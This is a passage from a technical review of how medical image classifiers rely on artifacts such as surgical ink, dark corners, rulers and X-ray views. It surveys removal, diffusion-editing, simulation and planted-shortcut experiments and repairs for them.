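| ISIC | 82.0% → 67.5% | 85.4% → 89.4% |

Both rows fit the idea that dark corners raise malignancy scores. Removing the corners eliminated about half of the HAM-trained classifiers' false alarms. For the ISIC-trained classifiers, removal did more harm than good, because many melanomas had crossed the threshold only because the corners raised their scores. A hospital that removed dark corners from its images without adjusting the threshold could therefore miss more cancers.

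Maron and colleagues acknowledge that cropping also changes the resolution and may cut off parts of the lesion. The Heidelberg crops produced fewer false alarms than photographs that had never had ink, so cropping may affect the results in ways other than removing the artifact. Cropping pictures without dark corners by the same proportion would help separate these effects. If specificity rose just as much in those pictures, removing the corners would not explain the improvement.

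### Filling in dark corners

Pewton and colleagues filled in the dark corners of the images, which kept the scale constant. They trained a network on images without dark corners, then tested it on 4,124 images with real ones, half of them melanomas, before and after filling the corners with Telea's method.

| Size of the corners | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86% → 86% | 32% → 30% | 0.63 → 0.62 |
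| Medium | 91% → 88% | 24% → 30% | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Large | 99% → 72% | 1% → 50% | 0.58 → 0.68 |

When images had large dark corners, the network classified almost every lesion as melanoma. After the corners were filled in, it correctly classified about 200 more of the 423 harmless lesions but missed about 114 more of the 423 melanomas. Small corners made no difference, and accuracy across all sizes rose only from 57% to 59%, so the average alone would have hidden most of the effect.

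This network can't have learned that dark corners predict melanoma, because its training images had none. Its output changed when the dark corners did, so it relied on them in that sense, but they were not a shortcut. Pewton and colleagues point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so a large dark area may have resembled one. A removal test measures how a network responds to an artifact but doesn't show where that response came from.

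They also trained a network on images with realistic artificial corners. Its specificity on real large corners was 80%. Pewton and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the network to ignore corners, but their removal results suggest otherwise. The network flagged 39% of the melanomas and 20% of the harmless lesions with the large corners present, and 60% and 42% after a Navier–Stokes fill. These rates should have changed much less if the network ignored the corners. Unless the fill itself raised the scores, the network seems to have switched from treating large corners as a sign of melanoma to treating them as a sign of a harmless lesion.

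### Hiding the lesion instead

Another approach removes the lesion and leaves the artifacts in place. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, blacked out the lesion in both the training and the test images. They then covered it with a black box to hide its outline, and finally enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels of a 299-by-299 image, about 70% of the area. In a 2020 follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues repeated this after replacing every background with the same average image. The table gives the AUCs on ISIC images.

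| What the network saw | Original background | Same background in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Box enlarged to about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

An AUC of 0.711 with the lesion and most of the skin hidden is far above the 0.5 that a network reached on entirely black images. But the right-hand column shows that the black shapes were informative too. With identical backgrounds, images could differ only in the shape's outline, size and position, and the box alone gave an AUC of 0.670. Even the enlarged box shifts with the lesion's position and grows further for the biggest lesions. The original background added more information, since the AUC was about 0.1 higher with it.

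The experiment shows that the surroundings carry information about the diagnosis, but not that a normally trained classifier uses it. These networks had to learn from the background because they never saw a lesion. A network trained on whole images can learn from the lesion and might ignore the rest. In the imagined training set with ink on 40% of melanomas and 1.25% of nevi, a rule based only on ink has an AUC of 0.69, and that figure would be the same even if every classifier in use ignored ink.

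To find out what a normal classifier uses, researchers have to train it on whole images and hide the disease only at test time. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) did this with chest X-rays and five findings, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. For all five, the models did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This is much stronger evidence that the models use the surroundings, though hiding the lungs doesn't hide all the disease, because the heart stays visible and fluid collects at the edge of the lungs. A radiology resident shown images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 findings present, so most of what the models used was probably not something a doctor would recognize. Still, a model may fall back on the surroundings when the lungs are hidden but give the surroundings little weight when the whole image is visible.

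Sourget and colleagues also showed that a small difference in masking can reveal the diagnosis to a model. They trained a glaucoma classifier on eye photographs cut down to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. When they slightly enlarged the cut-out for only one diagnostic group, the AUC rose to 1.0. Any removal method that treats diseased and healthy images differently, even by a few pixels, can itself change the model's performance.

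### Erasing arrows from exam questions

Newer models answer written questions about medical images, which often contain an arrow or circle added to point out the finding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, erased such marks and asked the questions again. From six collections of multiple-choice questions, they identified 856 in which a mark strongly hinted at the answer, and tried to edit a sample of 370. Software redrew a small crop around each mark and pasted it back, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Of the results, 200 pairs of original and edited versions passed an automated check. Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edits and judged 45 valid.

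Each model answered both versions ten times. Removing the marks lowered accuracy by 3.75 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.20 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, but by only 0.05 for GPT-5.4 and MedGemma-27B. Even the largest drop is a net loss of seven or eight questions out of 200.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to these effects, since some models often mentioned the arrows but lost little accuracy without them. Wang and colleagues therefore counted how often a model used the mark in its explanation, answered correctly, and then got the edited version wrong. This happened in 14.3% of the cases where GPT-5.4-mini used a mark and 1.7% of those where MedGemma-27B did. Some of these errors could be due to chance, and repeated runs on the unedited images would show how many.

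Small effects are also less reassuring here than for a skin classifier. Across all questions in the six collections, 13 open models averaged 62.6% with the image and 54.0% with the text alone. If a model can often answer without the image, erasing an arrow can change the result only slightly. An arrow also differs from surgical ink because it points to real evidence. A doctor might do worse without it too, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the arrow in place of the finding.

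The researchers did not try to erase tubes, implants or surgical hardware because this could change the medical content of the image. They found only nine questions in which such a device clearly revealed the answer, and recommended excluding them.

### When removal and insertion disagree

Adding an artifact measures its effect on lesions photographed without it, and removing one measures its effect on lesions photographed with it. Doctors don't ink moles at random, so the two groups of lesions differ. The results of the two tests should agree if the added artifact looks real, the removal leaves natural-looking skin, and the classifier responds to the artifact the same way in both groups.

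Even then, the changes in score can look very different. In the earlier example, ink raised a nevus's score from 0.05 to 0.72, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 50. If ink has the same effect on the odds for a melanoma that scores 0.999 with ink, removing it lowers the score only to 0.95. Researchers should compare the changes in odds before concluding that the two tests disagree.

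If inserting an artifact has a large effect and removing it has a small one, the inserted artifact may have looked odd, or the removal may have left a trace that the network still detects. Other cues could also be keeping the score up. For example, a lesion that worried a doctor may have both ink and a ruler beside it, and erasing the ink leaves the ruler. If removal has the larger effect, the most likely cause is a side effect of the removal, such as the change of scale from cropping, though an unconvincing imitation in the insertion test would give the same pattern.

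Researchers can measure the removal method's error by adding a ruler to a clean photograph and then removing it, since they know what the skin underneath looked like. If the model gives the clean photograph a score of 0.10, the version with the ruler 0.60 and the restored version 0.25, the removal test would underestimate the ruler's effect as 0.35 instead of 0.50.

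## Editing artifacts and findings with generative models

Some changes to a medical image require a generated edit, in which a generative model, usually a diffusion model, redraws part or all of an existing image. Ordinary software can add or erase a ruler beside a mole, but changing the view of a chest X-ray alters the whole picture, including how large the heart looks. Researchers also use generated edits to add fluid around the lungs and test whether a classifier's pneumonia score goes up, because they can't give a patient this condition for a test.

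### How a diffusion model edits an image

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and teaching a neural network to estimate the noise. The trained network can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Because each training image came with a description, such as a radiologist's report, a written instruction can influence what the new image shows.

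Editing starts from a real image instead of pure noise:

1. The software adds some noise to the image, enough to blur details but not to destroy the layout. A setting called strength, from 0 to 1, controls how much.
2. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the instruction and once without it.
3. The software exaggerates the difference between the two estimates: guided estimate = without + s × (with − without). If the estimates for one pixel are 0.10 without the instruction and 0.15 with it, a guidance scale s of 4 gives 0.30.
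4. The software removes part of the estimated noise, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the image is clean.

A high strength setting allows large changes but preserves less of the patient's original image. A high guidance setting makes the edit follow the instruction more closely but often reduces image quality.

A mask can confine the edit to one region. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) used one to repaint only the background of medical images, but to produce training data, not to test a classifier. For ink beside a mole, the software can copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask, so the lesion stays exactly the same. Masking doesn't work for a change that affects the whole image, such as a change of view.

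Many diffusion models also compress the image before editing it and expand it afterward. The compression loses fine detail, so the output can differ slightly from the original even if the instruction is to change nothing.

### Ink, rulers and patches on skin images

Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, used a diffusion model to add one artifact at a time to skin images, producing pairs of images with and without that artifact. They studied the ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2 collections. The classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artifacts.

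This ranking of artifacts agrees with the Heidelberg result for ink and extends it to other classifiers and to colored patches. It doesn't measure the share of moles whose diagnosis would change, and it depends on how well the generative model draws each artifact. If the model drew convincing ink but faint gel bubbles, ink would seem more important than it is.

In a separate experiment, Jin and Ghassemi filtered the images and found that classifiers needed the low-frequency content, meaning broad areas of color and brightness, to predict melanoma. Generated edits therefore require caution, because if a generative model slightly changes a photograph's overall color while adding a ruler, the color change might alter the classifier's score.

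### Simulating the skin and the artifact together

In *OASIS* (2026), Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration simulated the whole scene instead of editing a finished photograph. They built a three-dimensional computer model of skin with layers, blood vessels, hair and a growing lesion, then placed a ruler, a colored calibration chart or a dark frame in the scene as an object. Rendering software calculated how light would travel from the scene to a camera. Rendering the scene again without the object gives an exactly matched image for comparison. Because the same simulated light falls on the ruler and the skin, the ruler doesn't have the mismatched lighting of a pasted one.

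The simulator also produces an exact mask by rendering the artifact in white and the skin in black, so nobody has to trace an outline by hand. The published set contains 48,642 images with masks, and each took about two minutes to make.

It covers five artifacts: calibration charts, rulers, dark frames, hair and blood vessels. It doesn't include ink, so it can't be used to repeat the Heidelberg experiment. Blood vessels are part of the patient's anatomy, and the researchers made them more visible by thinning one layer of the simulated skin. A classifier that responded to that change would not necessarily be relying on an artifact.

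The main experiments tested segmentation, the task of outlining a lesion. Adding simulated images to the training data improved the outlines in real photographs of darker skin but did not significantly change them in photographs of lighter skin. Sizikova and colleagues chose not to test diagnosis because a simulated lesion has no biopsy result and doesn't represent any particular disease.

A test of reliance could still use the pairs, because calculating the change in score, dᵢ, doesn't require the right diagnosis. The larger problem is that the simulated images differ from patients' photographs. For example, their lighting is constant and diffuse, unlike a dermatoscope's. A ruler might therefore change a classifier's score for a simulated lesion but not for a real one.

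Researchers can also use the known clean image to check removal methods. They filled in simulated dark corners using the Telea and Navier–Stokes methods and compared the results with the true skin underneath. Telea's method was slightly more accurate for every size of corner. With either method, the typical squared error was about 2.3 times as large for medium corners as for tiny ones.

Simulated pairs can also be used to train a diffusion model to edit real photographs. InstructPix2Pix, a general image editor that follows written instructions, could not add these artifacts to skin photographs until the researchers trained it further on OASIS pairs. It could then add all five and remove frames, hair and blood vessels, but it had trouble removing rulers and calibration charts. The researchers judged these edits by eye.

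### Adding one disease and watching the scores for others

Chest X-ray models often score many findings at once. Sick patients tend to have several findings, so a model may learn to treat one disease as a sign of another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RoentMod* by adding a single finding to X-rays that had none. Their editor combines RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays, with a public image-editing program. They set its strength to 0.4 and its guidance scale to 4 after a radiologist compared 100 combinations of settings on five X-rays.

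The researchers made six edited copies of each X-ray, each showing one added finding: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema), fluid around the lungs (effusion), pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. They then ran four existing models on the original and the copies. Because the models use their probability scales differently, the researchers converted each score to a percentile. For example, a rise from the 30th to the 80th percentile for hernia means that the original scored higher than 30% of the X-rays in the collection and the edited copy scored higher than 80%.

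Adding one finding changed all four models' scores for the others. In Ark+, the model with the weakest effects overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points. Percentile changes can exaggerate the practical effect. Most X-rays get a low probability for a rare finding, so a tiny increase can move an X-ray past many others without bringing it near the decision threshold.

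A bigger problem is that the editor often added more than the researchers asked for. Two readers who did not know the instructions examined 800 edited X-rays, 400 each.

| Question about the edited X-rays | Readers' answer |
|---|---|
| Did the X-ray look realistic? | Yes in 745 of 800 (93%) |
| Did it show the requested finding? | Yes in 89% to 99% of cases for the six findings used |
| Did the heart also look enlarged when the instruction was to add edema? | Yes in 92% |
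| Did the heart also look enlarged when the instruction was to add another finding? | Yes in 35% to 50%, depending on the finding |

An enlarged heart often accompanies edema in real patients but has no such connection with a hernia. If a model's score for an enlarged heart rises after the editor adds a hernia, the model may be responding correctly to a heart that looks larger in the new image. Cooke and colleagues used the readers' counts as a reference for how often each pair of findings should occur together. A stricter test would use only edits in which a reader saw the requested finding and nothing else.

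The readers also saw no unedited X-rays. This makes the 93% hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many real X-rays they would have called artificial. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the editor might leave changes too subtle for people to see.

Both large general-purpose models, ElixrB and Ark+, tended to report edema whatever the editor had added. They may treat any disease as a sign of edema, or the edited X-rays may actually show edema, which readers saw in 46% of those edited to enlarge the heart. The models could also be responding to a trace left by the editor. Running the editor on the same X-rays with an instruction to add nothing would help separate these explanations.

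### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

Hospitals usually take chest X-rays with the patient standing (the PA view), but often use the AP view for patients who have to lie down. The view is therefore related to how ill the patient is, though it isn't a sign of any one disease. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the drug company GSK and Imperial College London, tested whether effusion classifiers relied on the view.

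The researchers used their editor, RadCF, to change the view of the test images. More diagnoses switched when the planted link between view and effusion was stronger. They also retrained the classifiers on a mixture of original and view-changed X-rays. The table shows three of the link strengths they tested.

| Planted link | Effusion among AP X-rays | Effusion among PA X-rays | Diagnoses changed by a new view | The same after retraining |
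|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 9.9% | 17.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Medium | 3.8% | 39.7% | 25.3% | 10.1% |
| Strongest | 0.6% | 81.0% | 59.3% | 11.5% |

When the link between view and diagnosis was strongest, changing the view switched an average of 59.3% of diagnoses over five training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points. Retraining reduced the rate to 11.5% and left the AUC on real X-rays almost the same (0.703 before and 0.712 after). In a separate experiment with ten link strengths, the rate rose from 11% to 47%. The lower maximum is not surprising, given how much the rate varied between training runs.

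The increase is more informative than any single rate. The same editor changed the view at every strength, so its flaws can explain a fairly constant rate of changed diagnoses but not a rise from 7% to 59%. The rates in the first row are harder to interpret. Even at the weakest setting, effusion was almost twice as common among PA X-rays, so some of the 7% may come from reliance on the view and some from the editor.

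The retraining result could be circular if the classifiers only learned to recognize one model's edits. The researchers reduced this risk by using one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to test the classifiers. The two versions may still leave similar traces in the images, so testing on real pairs of AP and PA X-rays from the same patient would be a useful further check.

### The causal assumptions behind the new view

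RadCF is meant to produce the X-ray that the same patient would have had if the hospital had used the other view. It treats every X-ray as the output of a function:

X-ray = f(view, sex, age, effusion, u)

Here u stands for everything else about the picture, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. The software works backward from the X-ray and its recorded view to estimate u. It then replaces AP with PA, or the reverse, and runs the function forward with the same u. The method is flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It learns a path between images and noise that the software can follow in both directions, and the noise at the end of the path serves as u.

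The result is the patient's true alternative X-ray only if u is independent of the recorded properties and no unrecorded factor influences both the view and the rest of the image. Frailty could easily be such a factor, because frail patients are more likely to have an AP X-ray and may also have more tubes and wires on the chest. If the model learned that tubes are part of how AP X-rays look, it might erase them when it switched the view to PA. A changed diagnosis might then be due to the missing tubes.

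The researchers say that they can't rule out such factors and that images and labels alone can't test for them, but they did measure whether u still contained information that it shouldn't. For one version of RadCF, a simple classifier could predict the original view from u with an AUC of 0.967, whereas a u with no trace of the view would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.761 for sex and 0.571 for effusion. The independence assumption therefore fails badly for the view, and the edited X-rays are best understood as this model's predictions, which may differ from what the hospital would have seen.

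Changing the view may also have disturbed the signs of disease. The researchers used separate classifiers to check the edits made by a RadCF model trained from scratch.

| Property the editor changed | Edits where the checking classifier still found the original effusion status |
|---|---|
| View | 72.6% |
| Sex | 80.7% |
| Age | 82.7% |

Even perfect edits would score below 100% on these measures, because the checking classifiers make mistakes. But the figure for the view change is 8 to 10 points lower than the others. The edit may sometimes have added or removed signs of fluid. Part of the gap could also come from the measurement, because the researchers used different checking classifiers for AP and PA X-rays, and changing the view also changed the classifier.

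### When an edit changes more than intended

The most serious objection to generated edits is that the clinical model's score may change because the editor altered the disease or left traces of its own. These unintended changes can be large. For example, gpt-image-1 made children's bones look more mature while removing labels from X-rays. In *Context-Preserving Dermoscopic Editing*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues warn that general-purpose editors often change the whole skin image and may alter signs that matter for diagnosis. They propose using a mask around the lesion.

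The GSK and Imperial researchers measured this for several editing models on 1,000 chest X-rays. The task was to change only whether the X-ray showed an effusion.

| Editor | Recorded view preserved | Recorded sex preserved |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, a general image generator steered by text | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| RadEdit, an X-ray editor confined by a mask | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| RadEdit without a mask, adapted by the researchers | 100% | 97.6% |

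The classifier used to check SDXL's edits predicted the wrong sex for almost a third of the edited X-rays. It is nearly perfect on real X-rays (AUC 0.995), so most of these errors must come from the edits. A change in an effusion score after such an edit would be almost impossible to interpret.

Researchers can check for unintended changes by running the editor without requesting an edit and comparing the output with the original. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* did this using LPIPS, which measures how differently a neural network responds to two images, where 0 means no difference. When the researchers adapted only part of the editor to X-rays from a new hospital, the outputs differed from the originals by a median of 0.092 and had visible distortions around the lungs. Adapting the image compression as well reduced the difference to 0.015.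 The researchers also switched each property and then switched it back, which should restore the original. Doing this for the view left a difference of 0.051.

These measurements show how much an image changed, but even a small measured change could matter to a particular classifier. Running the classifier under test on the unchanged reconstruction is a more direct check. Suppose an X-ray scores 0.20, its reconstruction with the same view scores 0.35, and the version with a new view scores 0.60. Comparing the last two scores gives an effect of 0.25 for the view, while comparing the original with the edited version would give 0.40. The researchers' control copies, which were flipped, shifted and recolored, can show whether a classifier is unstable in general, but they contain no traces of the editor.

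Subtracting the original from the edited image gives a difference image, which shows where the editor made changes. It is most useful when the edit should be local. If a model adds ink beside a mole, for example, any difference inside the mole is an error. The GSK and Imperial researchers used difference images to examine the removal of medical devices, such as tubes, and found that the patient's anatomy stayed largely the same. However, a separate classifier detected the requested device status in only 72.9% of the edits, so the anatomy may be intact in some images partly because the editor did not make the requested change. When an edit changes the view, differences appear almost everywhere, and a reader can't tell from the difference image which of them were necessary.

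Identity measures test whether the edited image still looks like the same patient. For RoentMod, Cooke and colleagues compared each edit with its original. They also compared real follow-up X-rays with earlier ones from patients who had developed the same disease within two years. The edited pairs were more similar than the real pairs by one measure and less similar by another. The result depends on which neural network makes the comparison, so a single identity score is weak evidence that the edit preserved the patient's anatomy.

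### Testing the editor on classifiers with a known target

Some generated edits can reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought to test, whereas the other methods here start with a suspected artifact. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Alex DeGrave and his colleagues trained a generator alongside a skin-image classifier and produced thousands of image pairs in which the edit changed the classifier's prediction. Dermatologists then described how the images in each pair differed. The five classifiers they examined relied on the pigment patterns that dermatologists use, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the color balance.

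In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined how far such results can be trusted. Their diffusion model generates skin lesions with seven adjustable signs from a melanoma checklist, including pigmentation and a blue-white veil. Moving one sign's setting from 0 to 1 with the starting noise fixed produces a series of images that should differ only in that sign.

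In practice, the settings affected each other. Turning up the pigmentation setting raised a separate model's measure of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it raised the measure of the veil by 7.2. At first, about 80% of the images in one test also had colors outside the normal range for real photographs. The average color of the starting noise caused this, and correcting it reduced the share to between 7% and 13%. Color errors matter because changing only the color substantially changed the melanoma classifiers' scores.

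To check whether the test could still give the right answer, the researchers trained classifiers to each detect one sign. The first attempt failed for the veil. Because the veil was so rare, the training images with more of it differed from the others mainly in their blood vessels and pigment, and the classifier had probably learned those instead. After the researchers matched the training images on the other signs, the test identified the correct target for all 16 classifiers. In a second round, with labels from another model, it did so for all 12.

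Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, which gave them no information about melanoma. The usual significance test still found a positive response in 13% of the comparisons. The test treated each generated image as independent evidence, so with enough images even a trivial response became significant. For classifiers trained on real diagnoses, increasing pigmentation multiplied the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23 on average. Relative to each classifier's normal range of scores, this response was about four times as strong as with shuffled diagnoses. Part of it came from the accompanying change in color. No dermatologist examined the images, so the pigment added by the generative model may not look suspicious to a doctor.

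## Testing models that were trained to depend on an artifact

Researchers who find that a classifier relies on ink usually also want to know whether it learned a shortcut. A before-and-after test can miss a shortcut or suggest one where none exists. The training images for Moleanalyzer pro are private, so nobody can check the Heidelberg result against what the network had a chance to learn. Researchers who plant a shortcut in their own training data know what the model had a chance to learn. A good test should show a clear effect in that model and little or none in one trained on the same images without the shortcut.

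### Recreating the ink effect with public images

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, trained models to depend on surgical ink or rulers, then tested them on the Heidelberg image pairs, which the hospital's team had provided. They started with 35,574 public ISIC images, deleted every benign image with ink, and duplicated each malignant image with ink 20 times, altering the copies at random. As a result, every training image with ink was malignant. They made a similar set for rulers, with 18 duplicates of each malignant image that contained one.

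They then trained a standard network, EfficientNet-B3, six times on each set. The images from Heidelberg's scale-bar study were not available, so they pasted rulers onto the unmarked photographs of the same 130 lesions. The table shows averages over the six runs.

| Planted shortcut | AUC, plain images | AUC, with artifact | Accuracy, plain images | Accuracy, with artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
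| Ink | 0.990 | 0.902 | 90.3% | 85.3% |
| Ruler | 0.999 | 0.831 | 96.1% | 68.2% |

The result supports the Heidelberg group's suggestion that markings may have been more common on melanomas in the training images. It indicates that such an imbalance is enough to make an ordinary network rank marked lesions less accurately. It doesn't show that the commercial product's training data had this imbalance. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei chose the number of duplicates to produce an effect about the size of Heidelberg's, so the similarity is not independent evidence. Their imbalance was also as extreme as possible, since no benign lesion had ink.

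The two effects also differ at a fixed threshold, where the planted shortcut didn't reproduce the commercial product's large rise in false alarms. Ink lowered the commercial product's AUC by 0.047 and its accuracy from 86% to 55%. In the planted model, AUC fell more, by 0.088, but accuracy fell by only 5 points. That model misclassified about 19 of the 130 marked lesions on average, so it can't have flagged many more than 19 nevi, compared with 58 for the commercial product.

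The study also lacks a check for false alarms. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained networks on the original, unskewed images for other experiments but did not report how those networks performed on the Heidelberg pairs. A network trained without the added imbalance might also do worse on marked skin, either because the original images already link ink with melanoma or because ink is rare in them. Testing one on the pairs would show how much of the drop from 0.990 to 0.902 came from the added imbalance.

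### A model that never saw the artifact

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, did include a model trained on clean data. They trained networks on 1,120 skin images and, as the artifact, added either a small square or faint random noise that covered the whole image. The table shows the results when the artifact matched the diagnosis in every training image. For the test, they spread the artifact equally across both diagnoses. The sensitivity gap is the difference in sensitivity between malignant lesions with the artifact and those without it.

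| Training data | Artifact in the test | AUC without artifact | AUC with artifact | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Square | 0.811 | 0.808 | 5 points |
| Planted square | Square | 0.745 | 0.612 | 84 points |
| Clean | Noise | 0.811 | 0.749 | 41 points |
| Planted noise | Noise | 0.498 | 0.521 | 100 points |

For the square, the test gives the right answer. The clean model barely responds to it, and the planted model responds strongly.

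The clean model can't have learned to use noise as a shortcut, because its training images had no added noise. Its AUC still fell by 0.062, and its sensitivity differed by 41 points between malignant lesions with and without noise. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise damages the texture the network needs to recognize disease. Someone who tested only this model might have wrongly concluded that it had learned to treat noise as a sign of cancer.

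Comparing AUCs is misleading for the model trained with planted noise. Its AUC was close to 0.5 both with and without the noise, so there was no drop to detect, even though the noise determined whether the model found a cancer at all. The clean model's AUC fell more, so by this measure it would seem more dependent on noise than the model trained to use it. The sensitivity gap ranks the two models correctly, and comparing the two scores for each lesion should too.

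Planted shortcuts can also show whether a test responds to a shortcut's strength. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) made nine versions of a training set, pasting a dark circle, like the view through a microscope, onto 10% to 90% of the melanomas. They tested each model on images with the same share of circled melanomas as its training set, then on those images without the circles. The circles raised accuracy by 0.2 points in the weakest case and 7.0 points in the strongest.

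Part of this increase is automatic because the stronger tests also contained more circles. But the share of circled melanomas rose only ninefold, while the gain in accuracy rose 35-fold, so the effect per circled melanoma grew roughly fourfold. For a model trained without circles, the two test sets are identical, so this measure is always zero and can't reveal a false alarm. Adding the same number of circles to the test images for every model, including the one trained without them, would fix both problems.

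### Training a network to discard the artifact

A before-and-after test can also measure whether a fix reduced a model's reliance on an artifact. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried two methods that each add a second output to the network. The main part of the network turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features. The original output uses the features to predict melanoma, and the added output uses them to predict whether the photograph contains ink. If the added output can't do better than guessing, the features should hold little information about ink for the melanoma output to use.

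The methods differ in how they remove this information:

- *Learning Not to Learn* trains the added output to detect ink but reverses the signal that it sends back to the rest of the network. Each weight in the main part then moves in the direction that makes ink harder to detect.
- *Turning a Blind Eye* alternates between two steps. It trains the added output to detect ink, then changes the features so that this output moves toward 50% "ink" and 50% "no ink". The penalty is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a confident answer of 99% to 1%.

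A hybrid combines the even-split penalty with the reversed signal. All three versions need every training image to be labeled for whether the artifact is present.

| Training method | AUC, ink | Accuracy, ink | AUC, ruler | Accuracy, ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.902 | 85.3% | 0.831 | 68.2% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.957 | 90.6% | 0.874 | 77.8% |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.917 | 83.6% | 0.938 | 83.5% |
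| Hybrid | 0.949 | 91.5% | 0.958 | 89.9% |

The best repairs recovered most, but not all, of the loss without harming performance on plain images, where every AUC stayed at 0.991 or higher. With Learning Not to Learn, the AUC was 0.034 lower on marked images than on plain ones, compared with 0.088 lower without a repair. The hybrid reduced the gap for rulers from 0.168 to 0.041. The six runs varied too much to show which of these two methods works better for ink.

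The repairs also provide some indirect evidence about why the AUC originally dropped. If ink had lowered it only by making the photographs look unfamiliar, training the network to discard information about ink might not have helped this much.

Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC on inked images, but accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was slightly lower than the unrepaired model's. The repaired model's accuracy was 92.8% on plain images and 9 points lower on inked ones, compared with a 5-point drop for the unrepaired model. Accuracy varied widely between runs, so the larger drop may be due to chance. The study doesn't report how many nevi changed class in each direction.

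These results are more encouraging than those of Bissoto and colleagues, who had earlier used Learning Not to Learn on seven artifacts at once and concluded that the method was not ready for the task. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out that nobody had tested the seven added outputs separately, so a few of them may have made the result worse. In their own experiments, some pairs of outputs worked badly together. One pair, meant to remove information about the camera and the ink, lowered the AUC on images from a teaching atlas from 0.819 to 0.573.

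### Adding artifacts at random during training

Another repair changes the training images instead of the network. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) pasted black frames or rulers onto randomly chosen training images, regardless of diagnosis. In the imagined training set with ink on 40% of melanomas and 1.25% of nevi, adding ink to a random half of all the images would raise the shares to 70% and about 51%. Ink would then be 1.4 times as common among melanomas as among nevi, down from 32 times. This works only if the network can't tell the added ink from real ink, because real ink alone still predicts melanoma as strongly as before.

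In the researchers' sample of about 4,000 labeled images, frames already appeared on 26% of malignant lesions and 5% of benign ones, so the experiment didn't need an artificially created shortcut. The researchers trained three kinds of network, then added frames or rulers to all of the approximately 7,530 test images and counted the predictions that switched. The table compares ordinary training with training in which each image had a 50% chance of receiving the artifact. The F1 score, measured here on unaltered images, combines precision and recall, and 100% is perfect.

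| Network and artifact | Switched, ordinary training | Switched, after repair | F1 score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frame | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% → 88.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2, frame | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% → 79.1% |
| Vision Transformer, frame | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% → 90.2% |
| DenseNet121, ruler | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% → 88.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2, ruler | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% → 89.0% |
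| Vision Transformer, ruler | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% → 80.3% |

The repair worked very well for frames in two of the networks. Before the repair, adding a frame switched two-thirds of the Vision Transformer's predictions, all from benign to malignant. Afterwards, it switched 2.1%. That is less than the 7.5% of predictions that Zimmermann and colleagues found changed class between ordinary repeat photographs, although their study used a different classifier and different lesions.

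The other results are less convincing. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the increase in errors as negligible, but the F1 score fell by more than 7 points in two of the six cases. A model can switch its predictions less often simply because it has become less accurate. For example, a model that classified every lesion as benign would never switch. A low switch rate is therefore evidence of a good repair only if the model still performs well on unaltered images.

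The amount of added material also had an erratic effect. When the chance of adding a ruler rose from 50% to 75%, the share of the Vision Transformer's predictions that switched rose from 0.5% to 3.9%, worse than with no repair. The researchers appear to have trained each network only once per setting, so such jumps may be due to luck in training. Six runs per setting, as in the ink study, would help show whether they are.

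### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Boland and colleagues developed a repair that doesn't need artifact labels for the whole training set. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the artifact, a fifth of the data in the main experiments. They then train a "student" on the remaining, biased images to predict the diagnosis and to match the teacher's predictions at several stages inside the network, where a shortcut may already have an effect.

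With planted noise, this method cut the sensitivity gap on skin images from 100 points to 7, and the AUC on images without noise rose from 0.498 to 0.767. On chest X-rays the gap was still 38 points, compared with 13 for a model trained on clean data. The method also requires finding images that are free of the artifact, which is hard if nobody knows what the shortcut is.

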